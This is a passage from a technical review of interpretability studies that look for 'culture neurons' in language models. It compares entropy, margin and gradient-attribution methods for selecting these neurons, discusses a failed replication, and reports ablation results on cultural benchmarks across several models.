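| Language neurons | 914 | 1,087 | 773 | 1,115 | 1,157 | 2,440 |
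| Culture neurons | 412 | 477 | 1,059 | 718 | 810 | 3,897 |
| Pure culture neurons | 60 | 80 | 644 | 264 | 221 | 2,462 |
| Pure share of culture neurons | 15% | 17% | 61% | 37% | 27% | 63% |

Over all six cultures, 51% of the culture neurons are pure, close to the original average of 56.7%. But the results differ widely between cultures. Two thirds of the pure neurons are Chinese, while for Danish and German the subtraction removes more than four fifths of the culture neurons. Danish also has fewer culture neurons than English here, whereas Namazifard and Galke reported that it had more.

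The six culture counts add up to exactly 7,373, the number of neurons kept by the 1% cut, so a higher count for one culture leaves fewer neurons for the others. Chinese accounts for more than half of the total. The genre of the texts may be part of the reason, since classical Chinese verse is very different from a modern encyclopedia. If so, many of the pure Chinese neurons may respond to a style of writing.

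When Yamamoto and colleagues ablated the language neurons, perplexity rose most on texts in the matching language. Ablating the culture neurons before the subtraction had the same effect, but ablating only the pure culture neurons left after it hardly changed perplexity. This is not surprising for Danish, which has only 60 pure neurons in a model with 737,280. It is harder to explain for Chinese, which has slightly more pure culture neurons than language neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons CAPE finds are really language neurons.

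Yamamoto and colleagues also tested the model on BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd, with all questions in English. Ablating the language neurons, the culture neurons or the pure culture neurons did not significantly change the scores. The researchers suggest that neurons that mainly support other languages would have little effect on questions in English.

The neurons' location replicated better than their function. The pure Chinese neurons lay mainly in the deeper layers, as in the original study. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond to token patterns typical of a culture's texts, which would fit their position near the output.

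The results may differ for at least two reasons. Namazifard and Galke used the base model, gemma-3-12b-pt, and instruction tuning may have changed which neurons are selective or how much the model depends on them. Yamamoto and colleagues also mention that settings such as the length of the input texts may have differed. The obvious next step would be to repeat the test on the base model. But if pure neurons mattered only before instruction tuning, they would be of limited use for changing how a chatbot handles culture.

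The failed replication is strong evidence against the importance of pure neurons in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, and it casts doubt on the original Gemma result. It is weaker evidence about the other three models. The 76.3% figure comes from Llama-3.1-8b, on which Yamamoto and colleagues did not repeat CAPE. Models may still have culture neurons that this method does not find.

The results on English questions are the most direct evidence of whether the neurons are independent of language. If pure Persian neurons held knowledge about Iran that the model could use in any language, ablating them should have made it worse at answering English questions about Iran, but it did not. The neurons might still hold knowledge that the model uses only when it reads or writes Persian, which the English questions could not detect. Yamamoto and colleagues tested their own neurons on BLEnD's short-answer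 questions in local languages. Asking the Persian questions after ablating CAPE's pure Persian neurons would test for such knowledge, provided that the model could still write fluent Persian.

Namazifard and Galke acknowledge that they tested only perplexity and call for broader tests of behaviour. They do not seem to have replied to the failed replication, and there does not seem to be a second one. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026), a study of how attention links cultural items to identities, cites both papers as work on culture-specific components without mentioning that one failed to reproduce the other's finding.

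The texts may be more of a problem than the entropy score. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, applied the score to models that answer questions about images. They put every question in English so that a neuron that merely responded to another language would not be mistaken for a culture neuron. Across three models and 25 cultural groups, they found neurons whose ablation harmed answers about the matching culture more than answers about other cultures.

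Zhao and colleagues got better results by subtracting a neuron's second-highest activation probability from its highest than by using entropy. The two methods can rank neurons differently. The neuron in the invented example is active on 60% of Danish MUREL tokens and 3.5% of the tokens for every other culture, which gives an entropy score of 0.90 and a margin of 56.5 percentage points. Another neuron might be active on 60% of Danish tokens, 45% of German ones and 1% of the rest. CAPE would rank this neuron as more selective because its entropy score is lower, at 0.87, even though its margin is only 15 points and it barely distinguishes Danish from German.

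## Studies that fix the language or cross it with culture

Language and culture vary together in the MUREL collection, but not in two other designs. Ying and colleagues cross language with culture, and Zhao and colleagues ask every question in English.

### Two cultures in two languages

Ying and colleagues took everyday questions from BLEnD, such as the one about preschool, and asked them about the United States and a second country, in English and in the second country's main language. They had 500 questions for each combination, and GPT-4o translated those about the United States that BLEnD lacked. With China as the second country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored as follows:

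| | About the United States | About China |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 83 | 70 |
| Asked in Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Asking in Chinese rather than English raised the score for China by six points and lowered the score for the United States by one. If the model were simply better or worse at Chinese, both scores should have moved in the same direction. Ying and colleagues call the advantage of matching the language to the culture "cultural-linguistic synergy".

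Asking about a culture in its own language raised the average score of eight models by 8.8 points for Chinese culture and 15.7 points for Indonesian culture. Asking about Iranian culture in Persian lowered the average by 0.95 points, which the researchers attribute to models such as Bloomz-7B that had little or no Persian training data. The gains are surprising because these models usually do better in English. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.4 in English and 52.4 in Indonesian on MMMLU, a translated general-knowledge exam.

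Asking about a country in its own language does not remove the models' advantage on American topics. When asked in Spanish, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74.5 on questions about the United States and 58.9 on the same questions about Spain.

Part of the gain may come from the scoring. An answer to a BLEnD question counts as correct if it matches one that the annotators gave. For most countries, annotators answered in the local language and reviewers translated the answers into English. A Chinese dish can have several English names, so a model might name the right dish in English and still be marked wrong. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot catch every variation in wording.

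### Neurons used in only one of the languages

To explain the gain, Ying and colleagues looked for neurons that a model uses when it answers in Chinese but not when it answers the same question in English. They first identified the "key neurons" for each answer, which are those with the five highest activations in each layer while the model writes it. The share of specialised Chinese neurons is then

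p = |N(zh) \ N(en)| / |N(zh)|

where N(zh) and N(en) are the sets of key neurons for the Chinese and English answers, and the vertical bars mean the number of neurons in a set. If the Chinese answer has 100 key neurons and 40 of them are also key neurons for the English answer, the share is 60%.

This share will be high for almost any question, because writing Chinese requires different neurons from writing English, so the informative comparison is between questions about China and questions about the United States. The share was higher for questions about the matching culture in Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and in Chinese and Korean in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was lower for the matching culture in Sundanese in both models and in Persian in Qwen, and in these cases asking in the local language had not helped either. Spanish did not fit the pattern. Ying and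 colleagues suggest that its neurons overlap more with those for English because the two languages are so similar.

They conclude that the specialised neurons give the model access to knowledge it may not fully use in English. But the causation could run the other way. If a model answers a question about China correctly in Chinese and wrongly in English, the two answers differ in content as well as language, so their key neurons will probably overlap less. The specialised share would then rise because the Chinese answer was better. Comparing only questions the model answers correctly in both languages would avoid this problem.

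Ablating the specialised neurons would be a more direct test. Ying and colleagues ablated key neurons only to choose the cut-off of five, using English questions about the United States. Their study is therefore good evidence that language and culture interact in a model's answers, but much weaker evidence about which neurons are responsible.

### The same effect in newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested 79 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, in 13 languages other than English. They compared questions about the local culture with general questions that require no local knowledge, rather than comparing two cultures. All the questions were multiple-choice, so differences in the wording of answers could not affect the scores.

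The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so the researchers used a Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing. It assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of a language model on one set of questions in one language, and b is the difficulty of a question, which is assumed to be the same in both languages. They then calculated three gaps:

- GlobalGap = ability on general questions in the local language − ability on them in English
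- LocalGap = ability on cultural questions in the local language − ability on them in English
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The GlobalGap measures how much worse a model is at the local language in general. It averaged −0.79 and was never positive. At that average, a model that answers 75% of general questions correctly in English would answer about 58% correctly in the local language.

The LocalGap averaged +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French but was negative or near zero for most other languages. After subtracting the GlobalGap, Zhang and colleagues found a positive KnowledgeGap in 98% of model-language combinations. For Telugu and Nepali, the average LocalGap was −0.27 and the average GlobalGap was −1.22, which gives a KnowledgeGap of +0.95. Someone asking about Nepal would still usually do better in English, but the disadvantage of asking in Nepali is much smaller than for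 a general question.

Translation may account for part of the 98% figure. The general questions come from a benchmark built on an English exam, so the local-language versions are translations. The cultural questions come from local sources, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translated questions are slightly harder, because of awkward wording or because the original is in the training data, this would lower the GlobalGap and raise the LocalGap, and both errors would increase the KnowledgeGap. Native speakers checked the English translations and the researchers removed the poor ones, but some of the problem probably remains.

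The results for the four commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) depend less on the subtraction, because their LocalGap was itself positive in most languages. The synergy therefore did not disappear as models improved at English and other languages. Nobody seems to have repeated the neuron measurements on models of this generation.

Zhang and colleagues excluded any model that scored 35% or less on one of the sets, so their results provide little evidence about languages that models have barely learned. Igbo, a Nigerian language, may be one of these. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares models' open-ended answers to questions in English and Igbo. For six of eight models, cultural knowledge scores did not differ significantly between the two languages, although writing quality was significantly lower in Igbo for five of the eight.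 Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more cultural knowledge in Igbo. One likely reason is that a language can only help a model retrieve what it learned in training, and most of these models had learned little about Igbo culture.

### Language as a cue and as a route to knowledge

The gain from a matching language could have two causes. The model might use the language to infer which country the question is about, or the language might make knowledge about that country easier to retrieve.

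Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, tested the first possibility with a different crossing, varying the language of the prompt and whether it mentioned where the user lived. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, as an American would. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. The model could give the answer typical of Japan, but prompting it in Japanese was not enough to elicit that answer.

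Across five languages and seven models, scores were usually more than ten percentage points higher when the prompt named the country in English than when it was in the local language and didn't name the country. For the small multilingual model Aya-8B in Bengali, the difference was 68 points. Adding one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a city, greatly reduced the difference. The English and local-language prompts differ in language as well as in whether they name the country, so some of the difference may reflect the model's poor Bengali. Still, the results suggest that language is a weak cue to culture. This matters because people seldom name their country when they ask a question, as *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

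Ying and colleagues name the country in every question, so their models did not need the language as a cue to the country. Easier retrieval therefore better explains the gains. For example, a model may have learned what Indonesian families eat at a festival from Indonesian text and stored it in a way that Indonesian words activate more strongly than English ones.

If so, culture neurons and language neurons may not be completely separate. For example, a neuron that helped a model recall facts about Indonesia mainly when the question was in Indonesian would belong to both groups.

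*Language over Content* (2025) gives this view some support. It compares the internal paths that a base version of Gemma 2 uses for different questions. The paths overlapped much more between questions in the same language about different cultures than between questions about the same culture in different languages. But a model has to process the words of every question, so this result would be likely even if all cultural knowledge were independent of language.

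### English-only questions about images

Zhao and colleagues looked for culture neurons using CVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images. It covers 39 country-language pairs, which they grouped into 25 cultures. They used the English version of all 10,374 questions, selecting neurons on one half and testing them on the other. One image shows tilgul, an Indian sweet made of sesame and jaggery, and the model has to choose the festival at which people eat it.

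For each neuron, they measured the activation probability for every culture, counting only questions the model had answered correctly. Their score, Contrastive Activation Margin (ConAct), is the gap between the neuron's highest and second-highest probabilities. They assigned each neuron only to the culture with the highest probability. For each culture, they then selected the neurons with the largest margins, up to 1% of all MLP neurons in the model.

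The entropy score depends on ratios between activation probabilities, while the margin depends on absolute differences. For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of tokens for South Korea and 40% for each of the other 24 cultures would have an entropy of 3.215, almost the maximum of 3.219, so the entropy method would reject it. Its margin would be 20 percentage points, which would make it a strong candidate for ConAct. A "Korean" neuron under ConAct can therefore be highly active for every culture and only somewhat more active for South Korea.

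The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating the neurons selected with each score.

| Model | Score | Matching culture | Other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Pangea-7B | Entropy | −0.74 | −0.37 |
| Pangea-7B | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Entropy | −4.43 | −4.44 |
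| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 |

In Qwen, ablating the ConAct neurons harmed performance on the matching culture far more than on the others, while ablating the entropy-selected neurons had no selective effect. Ablating random neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.19 points. The results for Pangea were similar, which is not surprising because its language component comes from an earlier model in the Qwen family. In LLaVA, ablating the entropy-selected neurons harmed performance substantially but equally across cultures, and the effect of ablating the ConAct neurons was only slightly selective. Few of LLaVA's neurons vary much between cultures. The standard deviation of the activation probability across cultures was larger than the mean in 0.03% of LLaVA's neurons, compared with 12.27% of Qwen's.

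The comparison between the scores somewhat disadvantages entropy, because ConAct never assigns a neuron to two cultures, whereas the entropy method, as Zhao and colleagues implemented it, can. If the sets for China and Japan share many neurons, ablating either will affect both cultures. However, another score, based on a neuron's deviation from its average activation probability, also allows overlap and still worked fairly well. In Qwen, ablating the neurons it selected lowered performance by 4.64 points on the matching culture and 1.31 on the others. Using differences instead of ratios therefore seems to explain much of the improvement.

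The cultures that consist of a single country and language have between 100 and 203 test questions each, so the average drop of 5.52 points means about six to eleven fewer correct answers. For one culture, a change of this size could be partly due to chance. The average over 25 cultures is more reliable.

Before the ablation, Qwen answered 57% of the test questions correctly, with each culture weighted equally. Ablation removed about one correct answer in ten. Either most of the model's correct answers about a culture do not depend on the neurons selected for that culture, or other neurons can compensate for their loss.

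The neurons selected for each culture are also numerous. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so each culture gets roughly 5,300, and all 25 cultures together could account for a quarter of the total. (The model's language component is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which supports the suspicion that Namazifard and Galke's total of about 100,000 for Qwen2.5-7b is too low.) For an average neuron, the standard deviation of the activation probability across cultures was only 1.5 percentage points, so many of the selected neurons probably activate only slightly more often for their culture. Zhao and colleagues call them "culture-sensitive" and do not suggest that they serve only one culture.

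Some traces of other languages remain even when the questions are in English. The answer choices for the tilgul question include Makar Sankrant and Rakshabandhan, Indian names in Latin letters. A photograph may contain a street sign in Korean, and the method counts activations on the image as well as on the text. A neuron that responds to such names or signs would look sensitive to culture. But it could not be responding to Korean grammar or common Korean words in the question, which is an important advantage over the MUREL texts.

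### Shared languages and multilingual countries

*Culture is Everywhere* (2025) notes that many cultures can share a language and one culture can include several languages. These cases are useful for testing whether neurons respond to language or to culture, because the two explanations predict different results.

| Case | Language account | Culture account |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and Mexico share a language | Ablating the neurons for Mexico harms both countries about equally | Mexico suffers more, and Spain suffers only where the two cultures overlap |
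| North and South Korea share a language | Questions in Korean lead to similar answers for both | Naming the country leads to different answers, even in Korean |
| India has many languages | Hindi, Tamil and Urdu have separate neurons | Neurons for Indian customs serve speakers of all three |

The evidence on Spanish-speaking countries suggests a mixture of language and culture effects. In a separate analysis of Qwen, Zhao and colleagues selected neurons for seven of these countries. Ablating the neurons for Mexico lowered accuracy on Mexico by 6.8 points (11 of 162 questions), and ablating those for Chile lowered accuracy on Chile by 5.1 points (6 of 117). An account based only on language does not predict such differences between countries, especially when all the questions are in English.

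However, ablating one country's neurons often changed between 7.5% and 12% of the answers about another Spanish-speaking country, compared with an average of 4.25% when another culture's neurons were ablated in the main experiment. The Spanish-speaking countries therefore seem to share many neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues, who used English questions, also found that ablating neurons for Mexico harmed answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most. The overlap might reflect common customs, Spanish names, or knowledge that the models learned from the same Spanish texts, and these experiments cannot distinguish between the three.

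When two countries share a language, a model can answer questions about one from the perspective of the other. Myung and colleagues found that most of GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea took a South Korean point of view. About 18% sounded unnatural because they used words found only in South Korea. The language account predicts this, but it may simply reflect how little text from North Korea is available. Models also did poorly on North Korea when asked in English, slightly worse than in Korean.

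GPT-4's scores for Spain and Mexico differed by 4.35 points, compared with almost 32 for North and South Korea. Neither gap shows whether the countries in each pair share neurons, since a model could use the same neurons for both and still have learned much more about one.

The results for India are too weak to support either account. Zhao and colleagues sorted the Indian questions into six language groups, but again asked them all in English. With the Hindi neurons ablated, the model answered 2 fewer of the 101 questions in the Hindi group correctly. But it answered 4 more of the 101 in the Marathi group correctly with the Marathi neurons ablated, and 4 more of the 107 in the Tamil group with the Urdu neurons ablated. They suggest that ablation sometimes removes misleading features, although chance could also explain changes this small. Even clear results would be hard to interpret because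 India's languages are associated with different regions, so separate neurons for Marathi and Tamil could reflect regional customs as easily as language.

Indonesia and West Java make a better comparison because their answers in BLEnD closely match. Asking in Indonesian raised the average score for Indonesia by 15.7 points, but Myung and colleagues found that models scored higher on questions about West Java in English than in Sundanese. Since the customs are similar, the difference probably comes from how proficient the models are in Indonesian and Sundanese. Ying and colleagues did not ask about West Java in Indonesian. If models scored higher on those questions in Indonesian than in either English or Sundanese, this would suggest that cultural knowledge can be easier to retrieve in a related language in which the model is proficient.

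CVQA would also allow cleaner tests than those reported so far, because it has Urdu questions from both India and Pakistan and Chinese questions from China and Singapore. Researchers could select neurons for one country and check whether ablating them harms performance more on questions from the other country that shares the language than on questions from an unrelated country.

Another open question is whether neurons selected with English questions also matter when the question is in the local language. Zhao and colleagues leave this to future work. Yamamoto and colleagues tested it for neurons that serve many cultures and found that ablating them also made answers in local languages worse.

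## Selecting culture neurons by their contribution to answers

Methods that count how often a neuron is active can pick out neurons that respond to a culture's texts but don't affect the model's answers about it. Yamamoto and colleagues instead use their method, CULNIG, to estimate how much each neuron raises the probability of the correct answer to a question about a culture. They look for culture-general neurons, which contribute to answers about many cultures, and for neurons that matter mainly for one country.

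### From a gradient to a list of neurons

The direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is to ablate it and see how far the probability of the correct answer falls. However, gemma-3-12b-it has about 1.13 million neurons by Yamamoto and colleagues' count, which includes attention neurons, so a single question would require more than a million runs. CULNIG replaces these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the probability P of the correct answer changes as a neuron's activation n changes. The attribution score at one token is

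s = n × ∂P/∂n

This is a first-order estimate of ablation. If P changed along a straight line as the activation went from n to zero, the score would equal the probability lost by ablating the neuron at that token:

s ≈ P(activation at n) − P(activation at 0)

A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients of all neurons. Scoring a model on all the questions took up to four hours.

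Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.03. Its score is their product, 0.06, so ablating it would lower the probability of the correct answer by an estimated six percentage points. A neuron with a negative activation can also have a positive score. For example, an activation of −0.5 and a gradient of −0.04 give a score of 0.02. LAPE and CAPE would treat this neuron as inactive.

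Each neuron has a score at every token, and CULNIG keeps only the highest. This departs from the derivation, in which the linear estimate of the effect of setting a neuron to zero at every token is the sum of its scores. If a neuron scores 0.06 at one token and −0.08 at another, CULNIG records 0.06, although the sum of −0.02 suggests that the model would do slightly better without it. The case for the maximum rests instead on ablation results. Yamamoto and colleagues also tried the mean over tokens, which is closer to the sum. Ablating the neurons chosen by the mean lowered Gemma's accuracy on BLEnD from 64.2% to 59.5%, while ablating those chosen by the maximum lowered it to 37.9%. They suggest that the mean dilutes the signal because many tokens have no cultural content.

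To combine scores across questions, CULNIG multiplies each score by the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, then adds up the results. Questions therefore count for more when the model is confident in the correct answer.

A high score may only mean that a neuron helps with multiple-choice questions in general. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore score every neuron again on the same items without the question. One item is about a common snack for preschool kids in the UK, with the options cookie, egg, fruit and jelly. The control version contains only the four options and the instruction on how to answer. If the neuron with a score of 0.06 scores 0.05 on the control, only 0.01 remains, so most of its contribution did not depend on the question.

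This correction is weaker than it looks because the formula multiplies each score by the correct answer's probability in the same run. If a neuron scores 0.06 with the question and 0.05 without it, and the correct answer's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.25, the weighted scores are 0.048 and 0.0125. Subtracting them leaves 0.0355, rather than the 0.01 difference between the unweighted scores. The control still helps in practice. When Yamamoto and colleagues left it out, ablating the selected neurons in Gemma hurt performance on BLEnD about as much but hurt it more on general tests. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell to 70.1%, compared with 75.1% with the control.

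Removing the question also removes the name of the country, so neurons that merely track country names would pass this test. To exclude them, Yamamoto and colleagues wrote CountryRC, a set of 50 short reading problems for each country. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from only one company and goes to work there. The model has to name the country where he works, which requires no cultural knowledge. CULNIG removes any neuron that ranks in the top 1% on these problems.

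The filter greatly affects accuracy in some models. Without it, ablating the selected neurons reduced accuracy on CountryRC from 100% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 100% to 0.13% in Microsoft's phi-4. With it, accuracy after ablation was 96% in Llama and 100% in phi-4. The filter removed roughly 700 of Llama's neurons, since the selection thresholds imply about 4,980 candidates and 4,268 remained. These may not all be neurons for country names. The problems have four options, so a model that had lost only the country information should still get about a quarter of them right. A score of zero suggests that Llama could no longer give a valid answer.

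### Results in six models

Yamamoto and colleagues selected neurons with 12,701 BLEnD questions about food, work and sport, and kept 10,331 questions about education, family and holidays for testing. This split prevents the method from succeeding just by finding neurons for specific facts in the selection questions. They took the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons before applying the CountryRC filter.

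The table shows accuracy in percent before ablation, after ablating the culture-general neurons, and, in brackets, after ablating the same number of random neurons. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model | Neurons | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 8,087 | 64.2 → 37.9 (63.6) | 78.1 → 62.0 (77.3) | 79.7 → 75.1 (79.2) | 78.0 → 78.7 (78.2) |
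| gemma-3-27b-it | 14,273 | 61.4 → 40.0 (62.2) | 81.3 → 69.8 (78.3) | 80.9 → 79.3 (78.4) | 78.3 → 78.9 (77.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 7,340 | 66.0 → 35.8 (65.5) | 76.9 → 57.1 (76.0) | 81.8 → 75.2 (80.9) | 79.9 → 78.7 (79.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,268 | 60.2 → 32.2 (57.8) | 70.5 → 36.9 (67.3) | 76.7 → 52.0 (72.8) | 73.9 → 69.4 (70.5) |
| phi-4 | 7,447 | 63.9 → 35.1 (63.3) | 78.3 → 57.7 (76.9) | 80.4 → 70.6 (78.9) | 78.6 → 77.0 (76.0) |
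| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 9,282 | 58.0 → 35.5 (57.6) | 71.7 → 56.8 (71.1) | 79.7 → 71.9 (78.9) | 78.6 → 78.4 (78.6) |

Ablating the selected neurons lowers accuracy on BLEnD by 21 to 30 points in every model; guessing would give 25%. In gemma-3-12b-it, ablation removes two thirds of the accuracy above chance, whereas ablating CAPE's pure culture neurons made no difference to these scores. Scores also fall substantially on CulturalBench, which was not used to select the neurons. The drop in gemma-3-27b-it is not statistically significant because results varied widely between random draws.

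The effect is much less specific to culture in Llama. Its accuracy falls by almost 25 points on CommonsenseQA, nearly as much as on BLEnD, and from 64.4% to 48.6%, slightly below chance, on the question-and-sentence test QNLI. Yamamoto and colleagues note that some CommonsenseQA questions are cultural, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular (Great Britain). But gemma-3-27b-it loses only 1.6 points on the same questions, so cultural questions alone cannot explain Llama's loss. Llama's "culture-general" neurons probably include many that support answering questions of any kind.

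The choice of comparison tests is a wider problem. MRPC and QNLI require little recall because they give the model all the text it needs. CommonsenseQA does require recall, and ablating the neurons lowers accuracy on it in all six models, though usually much less than on BLEnD. The neurons may therefore partly help the model recall less common facts, cultural or not. If ablating them didn't lower scores on chemistry or geology questions, the case for calling them culture neurons would be much stronger.

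The random neurons also tend to be in different parts of the model from the culture-general neurons. In gemma-3-12b-it, about a third of all the neurons counted are in attention blocks. At most a tenth of the culture-general neurons are, and most of the culture-general neurons are in shallow to middle MLP layers. Ablating attention neurons does less damage on the cultural tests. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, match their random controls to the types of component they ablate, and Floro and Benedetto draw random attention heads from the same layers as the heads they identified. Yamamoto and colleagues don't mention matching their random neurons in either way.

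### Whether 1% is a meaningful figure

Yamamoto and colleagues write that culture-general neurons make up less than 1% of all neurons. As with CAPE, this follows partly from the cut-off. To see whether the cut-off is reasonable, they raised the share of MLP neurons selected in gemma-3-12b-it:

| MLP neurons selected | Neurons ablated | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
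| None | 0 | 64.2 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.4 |
| 1% | 8,087 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| 2% | 15,426 | 36.4 | 57.5 | 72.0 | 68.7 |
| 3% | 22,770 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 65.2 |

Removing the top 1% of neurons lowers the BLEnD score by 26.3 points, and removing the next 2% lowers it by only 2.6 more, while scores on CommonsenseQA and QNLI keep falling at a similar or faster rate. Tripling the share of attention neurons had almost no effect. The damage specific to culture therefore comes mostly from the highest-ranked neurons. But these neurons do not hold all of the model's cultural knowledge, since the model still answers 55.5% of CulturalBench questions correctly without the top 3%.

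The researchers chose the cut-off using Gemma's scores on the same benchmarks they report. This somewhat favours the method in Gemma, but not in the other five models, to which they applied the same cut-off.

CULNIG could also label a neuron "culture-general" when it contributes to answers about only one country. The method adds up a neuron's scores over all 16 countries, so a very high score for the United States alone could be enough. However, the few neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues plotted question by question did contribute to answers about many countries.

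### English multiple-choice questions and local-language answers

CULNIG selects neurons using only English multiple-choice questions that name the country, so the neurons might matter only for such questions. A multiple-choice score may be a poor guide to how a model answers in its own words. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested models both ways, though on etiquette norms rather than facts. With the country named, Gemma-3-12B picked the documented behaviour in 83.7% of two-option questions, but only 63.2% of its free answers matched it. Naming the country had added 5.9 points to the first figure and 22.8 to the second.

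To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues used BLEnD's short-answer questions in each country's own language. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before ablation | Culture-general neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 51.1 | 42.8 | 49.1 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 57.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.7 | 36.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.9 | 20.6 | 39.4 |
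| phi-4 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.8 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 28.4 | 23.4 | 26.9 |

In every model, ablating the selected neurons lowers accuracy more than ablating random ones, which is good evidence that the selected neurons are not used only for English. But the effect is much smaller than on the multiple-choice questions. In gemma-3-12b-it, ablation removes about a sixth of the correct short answers, compared with two thirds of the above-chance accuracy on multiple choice. Many of the selected neurons may therefore help the model compare options rather than recall facts. The model may also use partly different neurons when the question is in Persian or Korean. Running the English versions of the same short-answer questions, which BLEnD includes, would separate the effect of the format from that of the language.

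### Neurons for a single country

To find neurons for one country, CULNIG scores neurons using only that country's questions, takes the top 0.3%, and again removes those that rank high on CountryRC. It then compares each neuron's score for the country with its scores for all 16:

z = (score for the country − mean over 16 countries) / standard deviation over 16 countries

Neurons with a z-score below 0.5 are discarded. For example, a neuron that scores 0.010 for Iran, with a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.004, has a z-score of 1.5 and is kept.

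This filter is lenient. If a neuron contributes equally to answers about 12 countries and nothing to answers about the other four, its z-score for each of the 12 is √(4/12), or about 0.58, so it could count as specific to all of them. The filter therefore makes some overlap between countries likely.

Yamamoto and colleagues selected neurons for eight countries and ranked all 16 countries or regions in BLEnD by how much their scores fell. Rank 1 is the largest drop. The table shows the average ranks over the six models.

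| Neurons ablated | Rank of the same country | Next most affected |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.00 | Spain (3.67), Azerbaijan (5.67) |
| Indonesia | 1.17 | West Java (2.00), Nigeria (7.00) |
| Iran | 3.50 | Indonesia (4.00), Azerbaijan (4.83) |
| Mexico | 1.17 | Spain (3.83), Indonesia (4.00) |
| South Korea | 1.00 | China (4.33), Indonesia (5.33) |
| Spain | 2.00 | UK (3.17), Mexico (4.33) |
| UK | 1.17 | Spain (3.17), US (5.17) |
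| US | 1.67 | UK (5.67), Indonesia and Mexico (6.33) |

The matching country is always the most affected on average, although the result for Iran is weak. The neurons therefore distinguish between countries, even though every question is in English.

The evidence on related cultures is more mixed. Yamamoto and colleagues point to the historical link between Mexico and Spain. However, almost any ablation hurts performance on Spain, and Spain ranks even higher when the Chinese neurons are ablated than when the Mexican ones are. Its rank of 3.83 under the Mexican ablation is only moderately unusual, since its average for the six sets that belong to neither country is 6.1. The reverse direction is more convincing, as Mexico ranks 4.33 when the Spanish neurons are ablated and averages 8.6 for the other six countries' sets. The link between Indonesia and West Java is clearer still. West Java ranks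 2.00 when the Indonesian neurons are ablated, compared with an average of 8.5 for the other sets.

Ethiopia, by contrast, never ranks higher than 11.5, possibly because the models have little knowledge of it to lose. Comparing each country with its own average, as in the examples above, would be fairer than comparing raw ranks.

Yamamoto and colleagues also grouped the countries by region and by language. Performance fell more on average for countries in the same group, though the size of the difference varied. For the UK's neurons, the average rank was 5.4 for other European countries and 9.5 for countries outside Europe. For Indonesia's neurons, it was 8.97 for other Asian countries and 9.00 for the rest of the world. Asia here stretches from Azerbaijan to South Korea, so the small difference may show only that continents are a poor measure of cultural similarity.

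Some sets of neurons were not specific to one culture. For example, ablating the Indonesian neurons in Llama lowered BLEnD scores for every country, and the researchers suggest that these neurons may be important for the task itself.

### Stored facts or a switch for "Iran"

A neuron that helps a model answer questions about Iran might store particular facts, such as what Iranians eat at work, or it might act as a switch that makes the model answer from an Iranian point of view. A switch should help with most of these questions, while stored facts should help with only some.

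Yamamoto and colleagues looked at questions for which Gemma gave the correct answer a probability above 0.5. The top Iran neuron, in layer 8, had a positive score on only 38% of the Iranian questions. It scored high on questions about Iran and neighbouring Azerbaijan, and the top South Korean neuron scored high on questions about both Koreas. The top culture-general neuron had a positive score on 29% of questions, spread over many topics and countries. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode pieces of knowledge rather than signals about which culture is relevant.

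The conclusion is plausible, but the method makes switches hard to find. A neuron that signalled "this is about Iran" would probably also help on CountryRC, where the model must track a country's name. The filter would have removed it before anyone looked at its scores. A switch could also consist of many neurons, none of which has a positive score on every question.

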